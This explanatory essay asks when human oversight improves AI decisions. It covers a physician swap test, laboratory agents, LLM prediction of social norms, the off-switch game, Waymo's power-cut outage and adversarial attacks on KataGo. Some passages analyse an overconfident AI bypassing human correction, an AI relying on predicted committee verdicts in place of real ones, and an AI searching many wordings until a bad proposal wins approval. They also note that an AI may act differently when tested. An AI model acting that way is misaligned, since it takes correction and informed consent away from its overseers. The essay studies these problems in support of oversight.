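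The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the decisions changed nothing, because the physicians had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. A swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. None of 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions did as well as the real ones. The physicians evidently knew something that was not in the score. For example, they may have known whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may not appear in the hospital's records.

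This is very strong evidence that the information exists, but the amount was modest. Each harmful swap adds two errors and each helpful one removes two, so random swapping would add about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients. The ability to tell matched patients apart therefore improved accuracy by about two percentage points. The gain might have been larger if the physicians had not admitted almost everyone, because a pair counts only when they admit one patient and send the other home.

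A positive result means that no algorithm restricted to those nine inputs could capture everything the physicians used. It doesn't identify the missing fact, and a system with access to more of the patient's history might have it. It also doesn't show that physicians should be free to overrule the score, since they may also do so for bad reasons, like the professor's friend. A negative result is even less conclusive, because a small sample can hide a real effect. With only 100 pairs, the result for the same physicians would have narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

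The physicians' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient is more likely to get an urgent procedure than one at home, which could make decisions to admit look better than they were. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small here, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and the data included readmissions. They acknowledge that the test does not account for such effects in general.

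The test is harder to apply to current AI systems because a language model may read a patient's whole file, and no two files are identical. The researchers suggest instead pairing cases for which a given system makes the same prediction. A positive result then shows that people could improve on that system, but no longer shows why, because they might have read the same file better. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much usable information human decisions contain that the AI's decisions don't, and the reverse.

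### Physical faults in automated laboratories

AI agents now operate equipment, and most of their information about it comes through software. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common format that lets agents control laboratory and factory devices. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used it to have Anthropic's model, Claude, run a routine protein measurement with a robotic arm, a plate reader and a liquid dispenser.

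Some samples foamed, and the equipment returned errors. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise these as physical failures, not software bugs. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, Claude first retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers told it that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. It followed this advice for the rest of the run.

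Claude could use the fact once it had it, which suggests that missing information was a large part of its difficulty. But the researchers told Claude how to fix the problem as well as what it was, so it isn't clear whether "there is foam in the well" alone would have been enough.

A second case comes from QuEra, whose quantum computers depend on lasers held at very exact frequencies. Claude wrote and tested a program that restores a laser's frequency after a disturbance, and the program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) credits a laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, with providing a "physical reality check" during development. More than once, he stopped Claude before it spent effort on "things that looked right and were not". noze adds that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

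However, the person on the spot can lack a fact that the AI has. QuEra also had Claude tune the laser to reduce noise, and used an independent instrument to compare the result with a specialist's manual tuning. The two were equally good across most of the frequency range. But near 220 kHz, the specialist's settings left a source of noise that doesn't show up on the instruments people normally watch while tuning. Claude had recalculated the whole noise spectrum after every adjustment, and its settings reduced that noise roughly a thousandfold.

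These are the companies' own accounts of a few pilot projects, so they don't show how often agents need such help. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) express the same reservation about the demonstrations, which no independent programme has checked. They suggest that human involvement is often most valuable when something unusual happens or an important decision is due, and less valuable at routine steps.

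### Whether better sensors could replace the person

If people contribute only facts, they are acting as sensors, and engineers can build better sensors. A gas detector works all night and doesn't get used to the smell, as a person does. A hospital can add a question about blood thinners to its form. The Model Hardware Standard already has a place for users to describe their equipment in ordinary language, including details such as the weight of a robotic arm that otherwise stay in a manual or in somebody's head, and an agent can interview them to fill it in.

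The laboratory pilots offer some support for this objection. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, noze reports that a camera detected bubbles in a tube and the system proposed spinning the tube in a centrifuge. At Genentech, researchers had to point out much the same fault themselves. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

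The objection seems right for facts that somebody has thought of in advance, and the swap test can check this. A hospital could add blood thinners to the inputs, match patients on that as well, and see whether physicians can still tell them apart. If they can't, and there are enough pairs to detect a difference, the new input has probably replaced what the physicians contributed.

The usual reply is that nobody can list all the facts in advance. A broken leg is easy to record, but someone first has to realise that it matters to a prediction about whether a person will go to the cinema. A bereavement, a bus strike or a fire at the cinema might matter too. An earlier recovery program written by QuEra's staff "could only handle the failures its authors thought to enumerate". The Carnegie Mellon result has the same limitation, because the researchers chose the six faults. Mint's *Anthropic’s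 new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* quotes Tetsuwan's chief executive, Cristian Ponce, on how much a robot needs specified just to move liquid with a pipette, including the liquid's viscosity and how fast to draw it up.

This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original claim, because noticing which fact matters is a capability. If a camera above the bench has recorded the foam, the system already has the information but fails to connect it with the error, and a better system might make that connection. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records and that the range of machine-readable data keeps growing. As systems take in more video, sound and free text, AI could notice more of what people notice on the spot.

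People still have an advantage when the sensors are wrong. Zhu and Cai give the example of a laboratory sensor that reports a plausible number after a calibration fault. Better reasoning about that number won't necessarily reveal the fault. But a person may see that a tank is overflowing while its gauge reads half full. A second sensor could reveal the problem too, if it doesn't fail for the same reason. QuEra's laser can settle at a wrong frequency and still look stable, so the program compares it with an independent wavelength reference before reporting success. That comparison needs no person while the program runs, although people at QuEra decided what would count as proof of success.

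People can also go and look. Zhu and Cai describe agents that ask a person for a missing fact or for help with a physical task. Some agents can hire people for this. One study they cite counted 303 tasks on the marketplace RentAHuman and attributed 99 of them to automated channels. A person who only answers an agent's questions works as a sensor, and the agent has to know what to ask. The worker on the building site needs another way to raise the alarm if the agent never asks about gas.

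The worker doesn't also have to estimate how safe the site is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who receive an AI's advice and make the final prediction themselves. In its model, they can beat both the AI and their own unaided judgement only if the AI's ability is below a certain level. Above that level, their misuse of the advice lowers accuracy more than their contribution raises it, and the AI does better alone. The more the person and the AI overlap, the lower that level is.

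One way to avoid that problem is to have the person report the fact and let the system recalculate the estimate. This works well for a report such as "he has a broken leg". It works less well when an experienced technician says only that a machine sounds wrong, because nobody may know how much more likely the technician is to say this when there is a fault than when there isn't. Pausing the machine until someone has inspected it may then make more sense than trying to calculate a new probability.

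## Human wishes, social understanding and the right to decide

Some of the facts an AI system needs are about what people want. Suppose a town council uses an AI system to help decide whether to close a street to cars. The system could be better than any councillor at predicting what the residents would accept, but the decision should still serve the residents' wishes, and the council would still have the authority to make it.

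### Predicting what people find acceptable

Language models already predict some social judgements better than almost any individual does. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked 555 people in the United States how appropriate various behaviours are in various situations, such as crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation from 0 to 9. AI models then estimated the average rating for each combination, and the researchers compared the models' errors with each person's distance from the average.

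GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, these three still beat at least 96% of people.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own opinions. Suppose everybody knows the average perfectly, but their opinions are spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A typical person's rating would then be about 1.6 points from the average, and the person would do worse than GPT-4.5. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of a shared norm, but they agree that future tests should give people and models the same task.

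The models also made similar mistakes. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the cinema and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there. Three of the four rated reading in church as less acceptable than people did, GPT-4.5 by 3.7 points. The researchers suggest that participants thought of hymns and prayers, whereas the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model is only a partial check on the first.

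Models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. The average correlation between estimates and ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

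The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire. When the question named no society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to their own estimates for the United States.

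The survey was not representative, since on average 70% of a society's participants were students. It also didn't ask people to guess the norms of other societies, and a typical overseer in California might guess Algerian norms no better than the models do. People who live in the society concerned make the useful contribution here, and an overseer may need to consult them instead of relying on general social sense.

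The evidence on emotions is mixed. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites both work by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, in which leading models outperformed people on five tests of emotional intelligence, and an earlier benchmark on which models did much worse than people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that, among nine models, those good at recognising emotions often failed to stay empathetic during a conversation. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o scored 14 on an empathy questionnaire, while psychology students averaged about 44.5. The questionnaire asks respondents about their own feelings and behaviour, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a model can predict someone else's.

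Models may also overestimate how harsh people are. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared people's reactions to someone who breaks a social norm with the reactions models predicted. Open-source models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%. Proprietary models overestimated contempt for acquaintances and strangers by up to 18%. Every model's predictions also varied less than people's responses.

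This lack of variety matters when someone has to decide for a group. An average rating of 6 out of 10 for the street closure could mean that all residents are mildly in favour, or that 60% rate it 10 and the other 40% rate it 0. A model that predicts the average correctly but underestimates the spread could lead the council to believe that residents are broadly content when they are bitterly divided.

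Most of these tests use short descriptions of people in general. They don't test whether a model would recognize that a particular colleague is touchy about a project because her last one was cancelled, or detect the manipulation that people sometimes caught in the rating studies. The models estimated norms better than individuals did, but researchers could score them only by first asking hundreds or thousands of people what they thought and using their responses to determine the correct answers.

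### What a person's decision is worth to the AI

If an AI system is supposed to serve someone's wishes and is unsure what they are, it has a reason to let that person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this reason in a simple model. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action that would be worth U to her, while not acting would be worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

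Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected loss she prevents.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

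7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. She can be wrong nearly half the time and the robot should still wait.

The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

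| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46.2% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33.3% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

These limits assume she errs equally often in both directions. If she sometimes allows bad actions but never blocks good ones, waiting is never worse than acting at once, although the gain may be very small. If she sometimes blocks good actions but never allows bad ones, waiting at 0.7 is better than acting at once as long as she blocks fewer than 86% of good actions.

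Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is then

σ²s − |μ|c.

Here s is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on whether the action is good for her. The second is what it would lose if its best guess were overruled at random with probability c. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of uncertainty and human error.

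The robot should not always defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure the toddler should arrive safely, and the toddler has little idea when to stop the car, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea.

But the robot's confidence may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.95 to an action being good when the true figure is 0.7, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot estimates that waiting is worth 7.4 and acting 8.5, so it acts. The true values are 4.4 for waiting and 1 for acting. An overconfident robot will therefore bypass a person whose correction would have helped. A robot with too little confidence will wait when it should act, which makes it of little use.

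The human in this game may know better than anyone what she wants, but to judge an action she also has to know what it will do. A resident who wants a quiet street may not know that closing it will send the traffic past her bedroom window on the other side of the house. If the human is always right about her wishes but wrong about the consequences in 20% of cases, the robot should wait for her when it is 70% confident in an action and act without her when it is 95% confident. As an AI system's confidence becomes better founded, the human has to be more accurate for the system to have reason to wait for her.

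One remedy is to ask her for something she does know. She could say how much extra driving she would accept for a quieter street, and the AI could forecast the traffic. This works only if the AI's model of her wishes includes everything she cares about.

### When the AI's model of a person leaves something out

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the person's preferences from them. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, the robot can learn what she is trying to achieve and do better than a robot that follows every order. Eventually it follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse her orders are, the more she eventually loses by having a completely obedient robot.

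However, this result assumes that the robot considers everything that matters to her. Suppose a delivery robot assumes that its owner cares only about speed and cost, in some unknown proportion. She orders it to take a slower, more expensive route because the faster one goes past a hospital at night. No weighting of speed and cost would justify that order, so the robot treats it as a mistake.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with considerations missing from their models obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant considerations in their models obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that followed every order. The researchers conclude that including too many considerations is much safer than including too few.

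They also propose a way for a robot to detect the problem. With one common way of estimating preferences, a robot with an adequate model should almost always agree with the first order it receives, because it can usually find some set of preferences that explains a single order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and checks whether each order, taken alone, makes sense under its model. If too many don't, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with incomplete models, and the others did no worse after the trial period. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

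An order that looks wrong by every standard in the AI's model may be the only evidence that the model is missing a standard. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping human orders that the judging view would discard.

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an AI has code for deleting files from someone's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and this is what running the code is worth:

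| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she does best to stop it on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2, for an expected value of 1. But the AI can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average and letting her decide on modern code is worth 2.5, so the expected value rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, the AI therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI shares her aims.

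If the AI could tell her which type of code it has, she could make every decision correctly and the expected value would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss. This is a good reason for AI systems to explain what they know before asking for approval, though the proof assumes that people can take in and use all of it.

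Partly improving what the human knows can make the AI defer to her less often, even when the expected outcome improves. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best plan is for the AI always to wait for her decision if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to act alone on one type of code. When it does ask, she can infer that the code is the other type, and knowing the exact version lets her stop the one harmful combination. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but designers who measure oversight by how often the AI asks would see this as a decline.

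These models include no penalty for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts one penalty for asking and another for reviewing from the value of the person's correction. In the earlier example with 95% confidence, even a faultless human adds only 1 point, so the AI would do better to act alone if the delay lost more than that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an AI that learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when doing so is safe.

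In all these models, the AI defers only when the human's decision is useful enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that avoids this condition. Designers would build an agent with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown even if it were certain about its goals. This seems a more suitable foundation if people should be able to stop an AI whether or not they are good at judging its work.

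### Predicting people instead of asking them

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide whether to act. An accurate prediction of her decision would be such a source.

This possibility came up in an online discussion of the work by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They had argued that people will need to keep providing input on human values because people are by definition more accurate than AI on this subject. A critic replied that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them. People cannot always be right about their values if their answers contradict each other.

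The researchers then clarified that people can be bad at describing their values or working out what follows from them. They argued that something is a human value only if people hold it, so people are the source of information about human values even when that information is hard to get. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action can't be in line with human values.

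This more modest claim seems right, but much less follows from it. A patient's temperature is a fact about her body, yet a thermometer measures it better than she does. Similarly, a machine can be better than people at finding out what they want, even though the wishes are theirs. The tests of social norms suggest that machines are already better at identifying average opinion on everyday behaviour in the United States.

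The critic next argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict it. Before an important decision, the AI could predict the committee's response and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet.

That conclusion follows if the committee's only purpose is to provide information. But someone has to decide which committee the AI should predict. A committee's verdict may depend on who belongs to it, what they read beforehand and how the AI frames the proposal. The critic had made this point about real people's opinions, and it also applies to predicted ones. Even an AI that perfectly predicted every possible committee's verdict couldn't tell from those predictions alone which committee should count.

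The researchers said that checking the predictions' accuracy would take some human input. The check could require fairly few human decisions. Suppose a real committee meets on 300 randomly chosen proposals and its decisions match the predictions every time. If the predictions were wrong 1% of the time, the probability of a perfect match would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true error rate is probably lower.

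The members don't need to be good at the AI's task for this check to work, because whatever they decide is, by definition, the committee's decision. But the check doesn't show that they decided well. It also provides little evidence about kinds of proposal that weren't in the sample, and people's wishes can change afterwards. The researchers added that an AI might behave differently when it knows that people are testing it. Their reply therefore justifies regular checks, including on new kinds of case, but not convening the committee for every decision. They accepted that human input could become more limited if the predictions proved accurate.

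The critic also argued that a real committee is easier for an AI to manipulate than a hypothetical one whose responses the AI predicts when making decisions. A predicted committee can't be bribed or threatened, but an AI could test many more proposals on it. Suppose each way of wording a bad proposal has an independent 1% chance of winning approval. A real committee might see one or two versions. An AI that tries 300 on a predicted committee has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and if the predictions are accurate, that version would fool the real committee too. To prevent this, designers would have to limit how the AI searches for proposals as well as how well it predicts people's responses.

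### Consent and accountability

Even a perfect prediction that someone would agree is not the same as their agreement. A surgeon may know a patient well enough to be certain that she would choose an operation, but still has to ask her. If she is unconscious and the operation can't wait, doctors may have to rely on what she would probably want.

A patient's right to decide doesn't depend on her being correct. She may refuse an operation that would clearly help her. Her doctors can tell her she is making a mistake, but they may not operate anyway. If accuracy gave people the right to decide, anyone who could predict your welfare better than you can would be entitled to run your life.

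Consent depends on understanding. If an AI system misdescribes the risks of an operation, the patient has agreed to something other than what will happen to her. She needs to know broadly what she is choosing, but she doesn't have to make the best choice or know how to perform the operation. AI systems have been more persuasive than trained debaters, so a system that both recommends an action and explains it to the person could win agreement that means very little.

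Members of a group may also want different things. If some residents want the street closed and others would lose customers, an AI could predict everyone's reactions perfectly and still not settle whose interests should prevail. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* adds that some of the demands people make of AI are harmful, and that oversight includes restraining those demands. The council's authority lets the town reach a decision despite disagreement. Its members are accountable for that decision, so they have to explain it and face the consequences. If they get the traffic wrong, they still have the right to decide until residents vote them out.

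There is some evidence that people care who makes a decision as well as what is decided. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to split money with another. Participants judged the splits less socially appropriate overall when a language model made them than when a person did, although they considered the same split the most appropriate in both cases. This is only indirect evidence about authority, because people may have other reasons to object to a machine dividing money.

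One objection to relying on human authority is that people may have that authority only on paper. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it.

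Suppose a company requires an employee to approve 600 AI decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 48 seconds for each, without breaks. The employee can't investigate most of them and may get into trouble for slowing the process down. If one of the decisions injures someone, the records will show that a human approved it. The approval added nothing to safety and made it easier for the company to blame the employee.

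This objection is strong against making people accountable for outcomes they can't influence, but much weaker against consent. A patient can refuse an operation without being able to evaluate the surgeon's plan, and her refusal is fully effective as long as the surgeon respects it. An employee who is accountable for the quality of 600 decisions needs enough time and information to find the bad ones, and the power to stop them without being punished. A legal requirement for human approval doesn't provide any of these by itself. If the company doesn't either, the managers who set the workload should be accountable for the mistakes.

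## Unfamiliar cases and taking over from the system

An employee who has to approve 600 decisions a day spends nearly all their time on routine ones. A company could instead let the AI system handle routine cases alone and escalate, or hand over to a person, only the unfamiliar ones, meaning those unlike anything in the system's training or testing. Escalation helps only if people handle unfamiliar cases better than the system does and can take over in time.

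### A list from 1951 and its critics

The belief that people are better at improvising goes back at least to 1951, when ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on which parts of air traffic control to give to people and which to machines. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) reported that machines of the time appeared to surpass people in speed and force, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing many things at once. People appeared to be better at sensing faint signals, perceiving patterns, recalling relevant facts years later, inductive reasoning, judgement and improvising.

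The psychologists valued human improvisation because a machine will attempt only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, whereas a person may try many. They thought this flexibility offered some insurance against complete breakdown in an emergency. Their example was automatic telephone exchanges that had failed under overload during disasters, when informed observers thought human operators would have got at least some calls through.

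Fitts and his colleagues called it "highly problematical" whether the telephone example was a general rule, and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do". They also doubted that people could watch a machine until it failed. People with little to do become bored and inattentive, and an air traffic controller can't decide well in an emergency without knowing where the aircraft are and where they were shortly before. The group therefore recommended that machines should generally monitor people, not the other way round.

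*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an approach often taken in industry, in which a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has removed the practice that maintained the operator's skill, and the operator has to work out what the plant is doing while trying to control it.

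Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the method of dividing tasks between people and machines by comparing their abilities. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automating one task changes the others, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to what remains. They would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than who does what.

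The list still has defenders. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) argue that the list captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines take over a function once they perform it better. They also point out that the 1951 report had already identified problems later called the ironies of automation.

Machines do seem to have taken over the tasks they do better than people. If that continues, they will also take over unfamiliar cases once they improvise better, so people's ability to improvise may not be a lasting reason to rely on them. Designers also can't learn from a list of abilities how someone who has done nothing for six hours can take control of a plant.

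### What has to happen for a person to help

Human improvisation is useful in an unfamiliar case only if four things happen:

1. The system, or a monitor watching it, recognises that the case is unfamiliar.
2. It hands the case to someone who is free to deal with it.
3. That person understands the situation while there is still time to act.
4. The person takes an action that works.

Suppose the steps succeed 80%, 90%, 70% and 80% of the time, each given that the previous ones have succeeded. The whole process then works in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%, of unfamiliar cases. Most of the failures happen before the person starts to improvise, so even if they always acted correctly once they understood the situation, the process would work in only about 50% of cases.

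Unfamiliar cases are hard to recognise partly because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 cases in a million are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones.

| | Unfamiliar cases | Familiar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Kept by the system | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |

Only 7.4% of the cases that reach people are unfamiliar. At five minutes each, reviewing all the cases flagged would take about 900 hours. Reviewers who learn how few are unfamiliar may start to approve cases without checking them carefully. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of familiar cases and still caught 80% of unfamiliar ones, 44% of flagged cases would be unfamiliar. But designers usually reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, so it also misses more unfamiliar cases.

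As with routing, people can add more errors on the cases the system gets right than they remove on the cases it gets wrong. If they wrongly overrule it on one in ten of the 9,990 false alarms, they add 999 errors, more than they could remove by handling all 800 unfamiliar cases perfectly. Escalation could still be worthwhile, because one unfamiliar case might be a chemical leak, while wrong decisions on routine cases only cause delays.

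The 200 cases the detector misses may be the most dangerous, since nobody looks at them. They will often be cases that look routine to the system, like the confident errors that routers miss. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller may keep opening a valve to make up for a leak. The pressure looks normal until the valve is fully open, then drops. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

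People are poor at watching for rare events, so a person monitoring the system may not catch what the detector misses. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems the automation had also missed, or followed its faulty prompts. The error rate was about 55% in scenarios where the pilots could have checked the information they needed.

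Understanding the situation takes time as well. Before automation, some plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to take over suddenly misses this preparation. Bainbridge concludes that the right arrangement depends on how fast things can go wrong:

- If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop automatically.
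- If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if nobody can make it reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
- If there are several minutes to spare, a person can work out what is happening.
- In between, operators can buy time with responses they have practised until they need little thought.

Simulator training works only for faults that somebody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends training people in general strategies. She finds it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't fit.

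### Driverless cars in a power cut

Advising a system demands less of a person than taking control of it. Waymo uses human advice for its driverless taxis in San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the company's driving software. An agent might tell a vehicle that a lane is closed, for instance, and the software would go on driving. The agent therefore only needs to understand the scene well enough to answer the question, without having to get used to the steering or know what happened in the previous minute.

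On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests at around the same time that a backlog built up, and vehicles waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its vehicles to pull over and park.

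SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported on a hearing about the incident in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo vehicles had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered the emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency workers.

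The base-rate calculation treated cases as if they arrived independently, but in a power cut, thousands of vehicles meet the same unfamiliar situation at once. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each request help once every ten hours of driving, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds to answer. Ten operators would share 50 minutes of work an hour and be idle most of the time. Now suppose a power cut makes each vehicle request help once every ten minutes of driving. The ten operators can give 1,200 answers an hour, or one per vehicle every 50 minutes, so each vehicle drives for ten minutes and waits for 40. To avoid a growing queue, the company would need almost 50 operators, who would have very little work on other days.

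Stopping while unsure also causes far fewer problems when one vehicle does it than when a thousand do. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. This is sensible for a single car on a quiet road, but on 20 December the stopped cars were part of the emergency. Koopman called the result an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

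A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing the street might then require moving certain vehicles first. An agent who answers each vehicle's questions separately may not see this, even if every answer is correct.

Many of the requests may have been unnecessary. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment. It has responded by giving vehicles more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company did not report how often an agent's answer changed what a vehicle did, so it isn't possible to say how much the confirmations improved safety.

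The change makes better use of what people know, because someone who learns that a whole district has lost power can send that information to every vehicle at once instead of confirming it thousands of times. But it only addresses power cuts, which Waymo has now experienced. In an earthquake or a flood, each vehicle might need help with a different problem, and a message about traffic lights wouldn't help much.

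### Whether people are still better at unfamiliar cases

Waymo's problem was mainly capacity, and more agents could have reduced it. If AI systems also become better than people at unfamiliar cases, having enough people available would no longer help much.

KataGo plays Go better than any human, but it can lose in unusual positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games without playing especially good Go. Its best-known strategy was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround and capture the ring, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it could no longer save the stones. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

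In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested two kinds of additional training and a different network design as defences. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found variations on the same trick.

These results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can understand. They are weaker evidence that people are good at finding such weaknesses, because a program found this one after extensive practice against KataGo. A person supervising a Go program who hadn't heard of the trick might have trusted the program's confidence.

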